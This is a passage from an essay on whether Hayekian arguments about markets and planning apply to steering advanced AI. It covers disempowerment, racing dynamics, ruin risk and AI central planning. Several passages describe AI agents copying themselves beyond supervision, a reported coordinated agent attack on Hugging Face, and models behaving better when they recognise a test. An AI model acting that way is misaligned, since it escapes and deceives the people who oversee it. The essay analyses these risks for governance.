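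Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could gravely endanger society by "going feral", their term for copying themselves without human supervision. The dispute is therefore largely about whether people will keep control of copying. Boudry and Friederich say that decisions about which systems to copy must follow "some overarching principles of planning", which makes their reply harder to use as an argument against central steering. Even if thousands of owners each supervised their own agents, one careless owner might be enough for a self-copying agent to escape supervision.

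### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that agents are selfish or own anything. They argue as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. In the United States, consumers' spending makes up about 70 percent of economic output, and about 60 percent of output goes to pay for labour.
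3. If AI replaces human work, both kinds of influence weaken. People without wages have less to spend, and a strike no longer stops anything.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The failures reinforce one another. Companies can use AI profits to influence laws, and a state that lives on taxes from those profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.
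6. People may end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, where they can't afford necessities. The wealth table shows the relative kind. It would become absolute if agents bid up the prices of land, energy and raw materials faster than people's incomes grew.

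Step 2 should trouble a Hayekian most. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, societies with disastrous rules have declined only because every society needed people. A company or state that could run on machines might survive even if its rules were terrible for people.

The argument is weakest at step 3, because people who lose their wages could still have other income. They could own shares in AI companies or vote for a basic income while their votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this, but expect companies to use their wealth to resist it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI will advance without interruption. If progress stalled while companies still needed many workers, those workers would keep their wages and much of their influence.

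### Whether human work keeps its value

An article from the Mises Institute argues that there will be work to do until people run out of things they want. Economists usually support this claim with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an agent can write 60 contracts or 20 garden plans in an hour, while a person can write 3 contracts or 2 plans. In the time each takes to write one plan, the agent could write 3 contracts and the person 1.5. If they trade at 2 contracts per plan, the person can spend an hour writing 2 plans and exchange them for 4 contracts, one more than they could have written in that hour. The agent gets each plan for 2 contracts instead of giving up the time to write 3.

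This guarantees something worth trading, but not a living wage. If anyone can run another copy of the agent for $1 an hour, its 20 plans cost $1, so the person's 2 plans are worth 10 cents. She still earns more by making plans than contracts, but she can't live on it. The reply therefore works only if agents' time stays scarce and expensive, or if people keep wanting some things from other people, such as care or live music. Rising wages in the meantime wouldn't show that either condition will hold, because in a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete.

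Murphy (2015), an Austrian economist, similarly thinks a superintelligent program would find billions of people useful, and asks whether anyone ever proposes wiping out all the horses to save natural resources. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the number of working horses fell steeply once people had tractors and cars, even though nobody set out to wipe them out.

### Property law and rivalry among agents

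The remaining reply is that agents can't take over an economy whose resources belong to people. Murphy makes it in FEE's *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had imagined one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses the robots to produce steel. Both would grow forever without a human customer. Murphy objects that if people own the ore, the robots can't multiply without buying it from them. He adds that the price of any input depends on what final customers will pay for the product. So machines could control only what they had earned by providing something to the original human owners.

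He is right that agents would have to begin by serving people. But nothing stops them from later spending their earnings on one another's services, and then some of the final customers are agents. People may also sell them the ore. Suppose a landowner sells her fields to an agent that wants to build a data centre and will pay twice what any farmer would. She and the agent both gain, but her tenants lose their farms. If there are many such sales, food becomes more expensive, even though no one has broken any property rule.

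When a reader asked what would happen if robots ignored human property rights, Murphy conceded in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* that someone might build a robot that "goes crazy and kills us all". Guive's later essay, *The case for AI property rights*, gives a better answer, arguing that agents who own property would have their own reasons to protect everyone's. The other American states could easily overpower Alaska and take its wealth of roughly $1 trillion. Guive thinks they don't mainly because every other owner would then fear being next, and investment would collapse. By the same logic, Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, although it is far better organized than he is. If AI agents robbed people, each agent would likewise have to wonder whether its rivals would rob it.

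Guive says this would fail if a single system became powerful enough to need nobody else, but considers that unlikely if AI develops gradually. It would also fail if agents agreed on a rule that only AIs can own property, or coordinated so well that they could rob people without fearing one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Agents with different developers and separate property would have more reason to distrust one another, so rivalry may restrain them better than it restrains agents from a single company.

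Even if rivalry restrains AI agents, property law protects only what people already own. In the wealth table, people's share falls to a tenth in 90 years without any theft, though those with savings still get richer. Someone who owns nothing depends on the value of her work, which agents could reduce without violating anyone's property rights.

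## Errors that trial and error cannot correct

The AI tutoring company that lost $10,000 a month shows how competition normally deals with a mistake. The loss appeared in the accounts within weeks. It fell mainly on the owners, and if the company closed, everyone else could carry on. Hayek's case for discovery relies on failures like this one, which are noticeable, local and survivable for society. New technologies can also fail in ways that don't meet all three conditions.

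### Harms that nobody could foresee

In a reappraisal first circulated in 2011, Witt argues that Hayek weakened his conclusion by leaving technological progress out of his 1968 lecture. Companies that compete on price and cost find out which plans work under present conditions, but those that compete by innovating also introduce products and methods whose consequences nobody can list in advance.

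Some of these consequences reach people through prices, as when a translation program takes a translator's customers. Witt accepts that the gains from innovation usually exceed such losses, but a higher average income may come too late to help the translator. She can't insure herself, because no insurer can price the risk from an invention that nobody has made yet. Hayek suspected that people who demanded "social justice" mostly wanted to protect their own position, but Witt thinks many voters support unemployment benefits because they want insurance that private insurers don't sell.

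Other consequences damage health or the environment. Witt's main example is chlorofluorocarbon gas, which companies used in refrigerators, fire extinguishers and hairspray because it was cheap and easy to handle. Scientists discovered that it was destroying the ozone layer only after years of large-scale sales. The hairspray worked, so customers kept buying it, and the companies' profits did not reveal the damage. The ozone layer could start to recover once factories stopped making the gas, though Witt expected this to take years, if not decades.

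Economists usually recommend taxing a harmful activity or letting the people affected bargain over it, but both remedies require someone to know about the harm first. In Witt's words, "what cannot be predicted cannot be taxed, traded, or prohibited". A society could rule out unforeseen harm only by banning everything sufficiently new, which would take away innovators' freedom and much of future growth. If it bans nothing, some people will suffer damage they never agreed to. Witt concludes that liberals can't settle this conflict by pointing to what planners don't know, and that voters have to decide how much risk to accept.

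This is consistent with the claim that planners are ignorant, since a ministry that had reviewed the gas before its launch would probably have missed the damage to the ozone layer too. But it undermines the conclusion that innovators should therefore be left alone, because they are equally ignorant of such harms. Witt's dilemma is less severe where people already suspect a particular danger, as they do with some AI models, because they can test for it.

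### How small risks of ruin add up

The damage to the ozone layer was slow and partly reversible. A failure amounts to ruin if it ends trial and error altogether, for example by killing most people or leaving them permanently unable to change course. If each trial has a probability *p* of ruin and the trials are independent, then

Chance of surviving *n* trials = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each trial carries a 1 percent chance of ruin, the chance of surviving them all falls below half at the 69th trial and is about 37 percent after 100.

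Averages can hide the risk of ruin. Suppose each trial that avoids ruin makes everyone 2 percent richer. After 100 trials, the survivors are 7.2 times as rich as at the start. If ruin counts as zero, the average over all outcomes is still 2.7 times the original income, so gains exceed losses on the whole, as Hayek's 1935 essay required. Yet ruin is more likely than survival. A society has only one history, so it can't rely on the average as an investor with a hundred separate businesses can.

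The 1 percent figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the risk were one in a million per trial, the chance of surviving 100 trials would be 99.99 percent, and a program that transcribes meetings presumably carries no such risk. The trials also may not be independent. If a whole technology has a 1 percent chance of being ruinous and is otherwise harmless, the chance of surviving any number of trials is at least 99 percent.

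People may also learn as they go. If they learn enough from each trial to cut the risk of the next by a twentieth, the chance of surviving 100 trials rises from 37 to 82 percent. But they have to learn from near misses, small accidents or laboratory tests, because after ruin they can't try again. A clean record is only limited reassurance, since any society that can look back on its history has avoided ruin so far, whatever the odds were.

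### Failures that spread

Hayek's negative feedback works because losses shrink a failing business. When a tutoring company closes, its program stops because nobody pays for the computers. But a program that copies itself onto other people's computers can keep spreading after its maker runs out of money, whether or not anyone benefits. Suppose one escapes and doubles in number every day. After ten days there are about 1,000 copies, and after 20 days about a million. If engineers then delete 99.9 percent of them, about 1,000 remain, and ten days later there are about a million again.

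Computer worms already spread like this. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount that worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and that for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. Defenders recovered without restricting access to the internet. They paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at installing security fixes.

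Trial and error worked against an ordinary worm, which follows fixed instructions, but a capable AI agent might change its methods whenever people blocked one. The AI Security Institute's replication tests suggest that this is mainly a concern with models stronger than those of 2025.

A failure can also spread without any program copying itself. If 10,000 hospitals rely on one model, an update with a hidden fault can reach all of them overnight.

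### A race in which more competitors can mean less caution

Competition may also make ruin more likely by rewarding haste. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. They assume the following:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
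- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*µ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *d* to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance when

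*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this value is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, adding teams reduces safety, because a team that was unlikely to win loses little by making its own AI more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

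| What each team knows | *µ* = 1, two teams | *µ* = 1, five teams | *µ* = 6, two teams | *µ* = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

At *µ* = 1, a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as the most skilled team could gain from skill. At *µ* = 6, skill can matter six times as much, so teams are less tempted to cut corners. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

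Teams are never safer when they know something about capabilities than when they know nothing. This result is awkward for anyone who expects competition to work better as information spreads.

The model assumes that racing for AI is dangerous, so it can't show that it is. It has one race and one winner, with no customers who avoid careless companies, no courts, and no lessons from earlier and weaker systems. Real developers release a series of systems and get some warnings along the way. The model does explain why competition can make tutoring cheaper but could make a different race more dangerous, if being first is worth a great deal and everyone suffers from the winner's failure. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, build trust or agree on common aims. Merging would also reduce the number of separate approaches, and Verdon sees having many approaches as the main advantage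 of competition.

### What people learn by taking risks

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), argued that taking risks makes life safer. He compared anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear. He criticized what he called "trial without error", the demand that innovators prove a thing safe before anyone tries it. If people can discover many hazards only through use, nobody can meet that demand, and forbidding the trial also stops people from learning how to make the thing safe.

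Short (1990) explains in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that the same objects and actions can bring both safety and harm, so banning them removes both. A system as a whole stays safe only if its parts face risks, much as an economy adapts because individual companies can fail. Wildavsky concluded that regulators should judge a technology by its net benefit instead of requiring that it cause no harm.

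Bans can also push people towards something worse. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, gives the example of needless safety measures that make flying more expensive, so more people drive. Where governments block nuclear power, power companies burn more coal. Similarly, banning hospitals from using an imperfect AI system to read scans would be a mistake if the alternative were a tired doctor who misses more tumours.

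According to Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky also objected that regulators who make today's safest practice compulsory stop people from finding a safer one. The American Enterprise Institute (2024) applied his work to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. The institute criticized the bill's premise that a government committee could choose the right safety measures.

Wildavsky made exceptions for dangers that people can predict well and know what to do about. For these, he preferred anticipation. Ten years earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error seemed able to spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

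These exceptions conflict when a possible catastrophe is also poorly understood. Low predictability favours resilience, but resilience doesn't help if nobody can recover. Much of the disagreement about advanced AI concerns such cases.

Short also points out that the backups and competing suppliers Wildavsky relied on can limit the damage from any one failure only if they don't all fail together. Wildavsky also inferred from society's growing safety that the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that scientists and public health monitoring deserve much of the credit for that safety, because they discovered hazards, such as damage to the ozone layer, that ordinary use had not revealed.

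### The victims of delay

Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Murder is the wrong word for failing to allow a treatment that nobody has invented yet, but the deaths of people waiting for it are just as irreversible.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the argument more carefully. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people have 40 more years to live on average without it, and 1,400 if it cures ageing. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

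(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom's calculation compares launching now with never launching. He deliberately leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out. A gain in average life expectancy also doesn't give anyone permission to risk other people's lives. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* warns that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks than would be rational for humanity.

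Waiting may also make the operation safer. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent today, and a person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying in the next year. If a year of safety research cuts the risk to 15 percent, her chance of living to see a successful launch rises from 80 to about 83 percent. If it cuts the risk only to 19 percent, her chance falls to about 79 percent. The value of a pause therefore depends on how much the research done during it reduces the risk.

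In most of the cases Bostrom models, the best delay is zero or a few years, but it is longer when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly. He often favours moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before full use. He also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. If safe AI could protect people from other catastrophes, such as engineered viruses, delay also leaves them exposed for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total danger only if AI is a large part of it.

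These considerations weigh more heavily against some restrictions than others. A worldwide pause might delay a cancer drug by years, but a ban on AI systems copying themselves without supervision would hardly affect a laboratory that uses AI to search for such a drug.

### When the authority is wrong

If one company abandons a promising method, a rival can pick it up, but a worldwide ban stops everyone from using it. The patients the method would have saved don't know whom to blame. Because a central mistake affects everyone at once, it also removes the comparison that might have exposed it.

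Kapoor and Narayanan give the American government's restrictions on encryption as an example. The government limited exports of encryption software, proposed that every product include a backdoor for officials, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. Court rulings and later government decisions reversed the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking possible. So governments do make large mistakes about technology, but a government with independent courts can also undo them.

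Kapoor and Narayanan also think that limiting access to advanced AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If a breakthrough made training much cheaper, the barrier would fail everywhere at once, and a society that had relied on it would be unprepared. They would rather help schools, hospitals and power grids find their own weaknesses, and screen orders for synthetic biology, because these defences work wherever an attack comes from. They admit that this requires many public bodies to work together competently, which the American government often fails to manage.

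Hsu worried that whoever ran an authority able to enforce a worldwide ban would control everyone else. The ruin calculation applies to such an authority too. If it had a 1 percent chance each year of turning into a tyranny that nobody could remove, the chance of avoiding that for a century would again be about 37 percent.

Most restrictions are easier to undo than the public release of a model. A government that holds back a model this year can allow it next year, although that won't bring back anyone the model could have saved in the meantime. Once a developer has let the public download a model, nobody can recall every copy. The difficulty of undoing some decisions is therefore a reason for caution about particular releases, and an equally good reason not to create a world authority with permanent powers.

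### Which errors can wait for experience

How much to rely on trial and error depends on how bad the worst failure could be, how early people would notice it, and whether they could contain it.

| System | Worst likely failure | When it shows | Whether people can contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcriber | Wrong minutes | Within days | Yes, customers switch |
| Flattering chatbot | Bad decisions by millions of users | Perhaps after years | Largely, its maker can restore an older version |
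| Downloadable model that helps people make a virus | An epidemic | Perhaps only after an attack | Nobody can recall the model |
| AI agent that copies itself unsupervised | Loss of control over many computers, or worse | Late, if the agent hides | Only while there are few copies |

Competition alone can deal with the transcriber, and it can help with the chatbot if someone measures the harm. For the other two, waiting for the first serious failure may mean waiting too long. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments therefore face a timing problem. If they act too early, they may lock in poor rules, but if they start building expertise only when the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late to help.

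People can also affect whether a failure can be contained. Wildavsky wanted society to "sample the unknown in small doses", and a developer can do that by running an agent on a few isolated computers, but not once the agent controls how many copies of itself exist. A limit on self-copying would keep the trials small while allowing them to continue.

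## Whether AI could give a planner the missing knowledge

The ignorance claim depends on certain knowledge staying with the people on the spot, and AI may be able to move it. Hayek argued in 1945 that planners would not know which numbers to put into their equations. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts that Lange later came to see the market as a computing device from before the age of electronics, and thought a computer could solve the equations in less than half a second. Earlier computers offered only faster processing, which would not have supplied the missing numbers. But an AI system that processed every delivery note and customer call might supply many of them.

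### A café and its head office

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) study this possibility with a theory economists use to explain who owns what inside a business. No contract can cover every situation, so the owner of an asset decides what happens to it in the situations the contract leaves out. The owner also keeps the asset if the parties fall out. Ownership therefore affects how much effort each party puts into making the asset valuable.

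One of their examples is a café chain with a head office and local managers. A manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. If she owns the shop and its ovens, she has more reason to make that effort, because it would still earn her something if she and the chain split. If head office owns them, it can coordinate the cafés better, but her effort would earn her nothing after a split.

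In the basic model there are two managers, and two numbers decide which arrangement is better:

- *λ* measures coordination. It is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when head office directs both cafés than when it directs only hers.
- *α* measures autonomy. It is the share of her effort's value that she could get by running her café without head office.

The parties divide the profit by the Shapley value, a formula that pays each of them the average of what they add over every order in which they could have joined. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's incentive is *λ*/6 if head office owns the cafés and 1/6 + *α*/2 if the managers do. Central ownership is certain to produce more in total if

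*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

If a manager could get 20 percent of the value alone, coordination has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. (Central ownership can also win below this threshold, because it gives head office more reason to make an effort too.)

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's assumption that only the manager can hold the local knowledge, and that her ovens are useless without it. Owning an oven therefore gives head office no bargaining advantage when the manager is absent. The coordination bonus no longer affects her incentive, but her income after a break with head office still does, so the managers should own the cafés. This turns Hayek's argument into a theorem and makes explicit the assumption that AI might overturn.

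AI could overturn it through two channels. One is to write down tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to explain it. Software can learn a skilled worker's habits from transcripts of her conversations, for example. Once head office can copy what the manager knows, the condition *λ* > 1 + 3*α* applies again. The other channel is processing. Suppose a chain has *N* cafés and head office can coordinate only *K* of them. If the cafés are alike, central ownership is certain to win when

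*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and *α* at 0.2, *λ* has to exceed 12 if head office can handle 10 cafés, 2.4 if it can handle 50, and 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

Some evidence of such a shift predates modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research that links growing concentration to spending on information technology, but caution that past trends may not predict the effects of stronger AI.

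They also list reasons why decisions might stay local. AI may keep failing on rare cases for which little data exists. A vehicle on Mars has to make many decisions for itself, because a signal can take about 20 minutes to reach Earth. Laws may require a human judge or pilot. AI can also give the café head office's expertise, which makes it easier for the café to operate independently. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy, though they think local control may do better in periods of turbulence and innovation.

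The model is a good argument that AI will move decisions upwards inside companies, but we can infer much less from it about a government. The café chain buys flour at market prices and loses customers if a rival does better. Its managers and head office both want more profit to divide. Also, nobody in the model invents a new kind of café.

### What more computing can solve

Solving the 70,699 equations that Pareto counted would no longer be an obstacle for a planner. Fernández Salguero (2026) reports in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* that an ordinary program calculated the output of 2,600 connected sectors in about 0.008 seconds.

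The same program compares a planner with two markets in invented economies of 150 sectors, many of which need one another's products. The planner sees consumer demand with an average error of about 3 percent. It calculates how much each sector must produce, including what other sectors will use, and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, 140 firms produce more when they expect better margins, and prices adjust over ten rounds. The "meta-market" works the same way but has smoother prices and larger emergency supplies. A scoring function then adds up 11 kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption and pollution, using 25 sets of weights.

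| | Average loss, ten economies | Average loss, five further economies | Essential needs unmet in a fuel crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.102 | 0.110 | 8% |
| Ordinary market | 0.307 | 0.313 | 78% |
| Meta-market | 0.268 | 0.270 | 67% |

The planner beat the meta-market in every economy and with every set of weights. An automated search found no conditions that would reverse the result, although it came close when supplies were short.

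Fernández Salguero warns against taking this as evidence that planning works better. The program gave the planner the full table of what each sector needs from the others, along with every sector's capacity and a summary of hidden local information. The firms made no use of that table and had no way to discover local demand for themselves. In a typical economy, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm at all, and no firm could enter them. The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, and it treated innovation as a risk of loss without letting anyone invent anything. (The firms had one unfair advantage of their own, since they could produce without buying materials.)

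The simulation assumes the planner already has the knowledge that Hayek said no planner could obtain. It is still useful against the claim that the arithmetic alone makes planning impossible.

*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) tries to defend a version of that view with a proof, within its own system of axioms, that no algorithm can determine for every possible economy whether some allocation would achieve a given policy goal. Even if the proof is right, it would not rule out good answers for most real economies. Engineers routinely check whether particular programs will stop running, even though no algorithm can determine this for every possible program.

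### Prices that nobody has bid yet

In *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*, a Human Progress article that the Wall Street Journal published in July 2025, Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke answer three proposals for guiding a whole economy with AI. They argue that bidding creates prices, so prices don't exist beforehand for a computer to collect. The price of steel, for example, forms when builders of railways and hospitals bid for it with money they could lose. An AI planner that abolished the bidding would have only old prices, from an economy that no longer existed.

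The economist Weiying Zhang, quoted in Cafe Hayek (2025), argues that the "big data" a planner would use comes from what people freely do in markets, so it would disappear if everyone followed government orders. Tupy and Boettke add that people would hoard, barter or stop investing to protect themselves from the plan, which would make the remaining data misleading.

This argument is convincing against a plan that abolishes trade in steel and machines, though Zhang overstates it a little. Under Lange's planning board, shoppers would still choose what to buy, and a computer could record their choices. The argument is weaker against one of the three proposals, the law professor Ted Parson's "Max", an AI that would leave markets in place and add taxes and subsidies to correct for harm to third parties. People would still bid, so prices would still form. Max would need estimates of the harm each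 product does, but market prices don't reveal that either. Tupy and Boettke's better objection to Max is that politicians might influence the prices it learns from.

In *Big Data, Quantum Computing, and the Economic Calculation Debate*, Phelan and Wenzel (2023) conclude that markets would be hard to replace even if there were no limits on the amount, speed or variety of data, because markets do more than bring scattered information together.

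Cosmos Institute gives three examples of other knowledge a planner would lack. In the first, a business owner asks his bank for more time to repay a loan. The bank manager senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he has changed since their past meetings, but she couldn't list these signs. Cosmos Institute concedes that AI has learned to drive, which was once a standard example of tacit knowledge, but considers judging people a different kind of task.

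That may be so, but a bank could test it. It could have its managers and an AI system each judge 1,000 such requests, grant them all, and see whose predictions were more accurate. The bank would lose money on some bad loans, but it would have to grant every request because it can't find out whether a borrower it refused would have repaid. The experiment is possible in principle, and until someone runs it, nobody can be sure that the managers would predict better than the AI.

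In the second example, from Kirzner, a mother pays a travelling salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething baby, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear container, which she could have made for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had never thought of using them. A computer with every fact in the economy might also fail to see how to use them.

The third is the Walkman. Sony's surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched one anyway in 1979, over his colleagues' objections. People came to want it partly because it existed, so a planner could not have found that demand in any data from 1978.

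### If AI can run experiments and businesses

Tupy and Boettke write that an algorithm can't discover what nobody has imagined. This may be true of a system that only extrapolates from records. But an AI system could propose a tape player without a record button, order 500 from a factory, put them in ten shops and see who buys them. A ministry could run such trials itself, and the knowledge would still come from trying things, as Hayek thought.

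Phelan (2020), in *Can entrepreneurship be learned by intelligent machines*, asks whether machines could take over the entrepreneur's role. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* quotes his view that a machine makes a poor entrepreneur because people have to tell it what to care about. But the instruction can be as broad as "find something people will pay more for than it costs to make", which is roughly what an investor asks of a founder. Claudius worked under such an instruction and eventually made a profit in most weeks, though its customers gave it many ideas.

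An AI entrepreneur also has no savings to lose, and Tupy and Boettke and the Cosmos essay both stress the importance of having something at stake. If Alchian is right that firms survive by making a profit, whatever their managers intend, this matters less than they think, as long as losses actually close a firm. A ministry that owned 1,000 AI-run businesses would find it hard to let one close, because it could always cover the losses of a business it liked, as Anthropic covered Claudius's. Tupy and Boettke's research on formerly socialist countries supports this worry, since they found that prices became informative again only after private exchange and budget discipline returned.

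Another difficulty is that if copies of one model ran all 1,000 businesses, they would tend to try the same things. The ministry could use several models, give each business its own budget, let the businesses bid against one another for steel and staff, and promise never to rescue any of them. Each step would help the ministry discover more but leave it with less of a plan. It would also have to restrain its own software. Gmeiner and Harper point out that an AI system built to enforce a plan looks for anomalies, and an entrepreneur is an anomaly because she succeeds at something nobody has done before.

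The replies are therefore partly right. Someone has to run the trials, there have to be many different ones, and those that fail have to end. It is less clear that each trial needs a private owner.

Experiments would not tell a planner what to aim for. Gmeiner and Harper give the example of a cancer drug that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and extends a dying patient's life by two or three months. An AI system told to preserve life would buy the drug, but it would spend the money on other patients if told to get the most health for it. They think AI seriously undercuts Mises's and Hayek's arguments about calculation but does not solve this problem. The Mises Institute makes the same point about choosing between a bridge and a hospital, and argues that only market prices can settle the choice. But under market prices the drug would go to whichever patient could pay, and governments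 in most countries already make many of the decisions about bridges and hospitals.

People who want something from the planner would also try to deceive it. Gmeiner and Harper mention drivers who put a mannequin in the passenger seat so they can use carpool lanes. Cameras and AI could catch more of this, but people could also use AI to cheat. The toy maker who wrote "$45" on the tin form could now use it to generate 300 pages of convincing false accounts to attach.

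### Private planners

The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in Project Syndicate in 2023 that using AI for central planning is an interesting thought experiment but only a superficial challenge to Hayek. He doubts that AI could collect and compute everything that markets do, and he would fear the planner's power even if it could. In his account, the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, which killed five million people, happened because Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, not because he miscalculated.

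Acemoglu sees a deeper challenge in private companies. Hayek assumed that markets keep the use of information decentralized, but the companies leading AI development are centralizing it, and much of humanity may end up getting its information from the same model. Acemoglu still wants decentralization, but he concludes that preserving it may require regulation, which reverses the lesson people usually draw from Hayek.

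Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model helps explain how this could happen without a government ordering it. If a chain that copies its managers' knowledge makes more money, competition will favour large chains. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that large companies can lobby more effectively, and that people may study less if they no longer make the decisions that reward knowledge. The laws they list that could slow the process include merger control, rules that let customers take their data to a rival, and requirements that different companies' systems work together.

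A Hayekian can answer that a company has to persuade its customers, whereas a ministry can compel them. This is a strong answer as long as customers can leave easily. Suppose a café owner has used one AI service for five years, and it has learned her recipes, suppliers and regular customers. She is free to leave, but she would have to start again with a new service. A law that let her take those records with her would make leaving easier, and no official would have to know which service is better. Breaking up a large company is riskier, because its size may come from the real gains in coordination that *λ* measures.

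### Predicting AI with AI

The economist Alex Tabarrok, in *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), points out that a planner's AI would have to predict an economy full of other AI systems. Companies and individuals will use these systems to make decisions, and each system will have to account for what the others do. He expects none to be far enough ahead to predict the rest. More computing power would help the planner, but it would also make the economy more complex.

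The number of pairs of agents who could deal with each other is a rough measure of the planner's problem. There are about 500,000 possible pairs among 1,000 agents, and about 50 million among 10,000. Because a tenfold increase in agents produces a hundredfold increase in pairs, a planner whose computing power also grew tenfold would fall behind. A planner could avoid this by requiring every agent to deal only with the centre, which would need just 10,000 links for 10,000 agents. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count this reduction as an advantage of having a head office. But the requirement makes the economy easier to predict by preventing dealings that might have led to discoveries.

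Tabarrok's argument fails if one system gets far ahead of the others, which is the situation Verdon fears most. Otherwise it applies especially well to AI itself. Suppose a ministry wants to know which AI systems will be worth having in three years. It has to predict what developers will build, and they use AI to design their next systems. A better forecasting model wouldn't give the ministry a lasting advantage, because the developers would have it too, probably earlier. The ministry might have to rent the model from a company it regulates. Its forecasts would also change what developers build. If it announced that AI for law firms looked most promising and offered grants, developers would move into legal work whether or not the forecast had been right.

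Measuring a system that already exists is much easier. A regulator can run a finished model 10,000 times on isolated computers and count how often it tries to copy itself, and AI can make such tests easier to write and check. Unlike a market, which reacts to forecasts about it, a finished model stays the same from one run to the next. But the model might recognize a test and behave better than usual, or a closely related model used to judge it might share its blind spots, as Claudius's AI boss did. The results also go out of date. If the developer releases an update every month, by June hardly anyone is using the version tested in January.

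## What each way of steering AI requires an authority to know

How much an authority has to know depends on the kind of decision it tries to make. A regulator can find out what a finished model does, even if the results soon go out of date, but not what developers will invent next.

### Rules and commands

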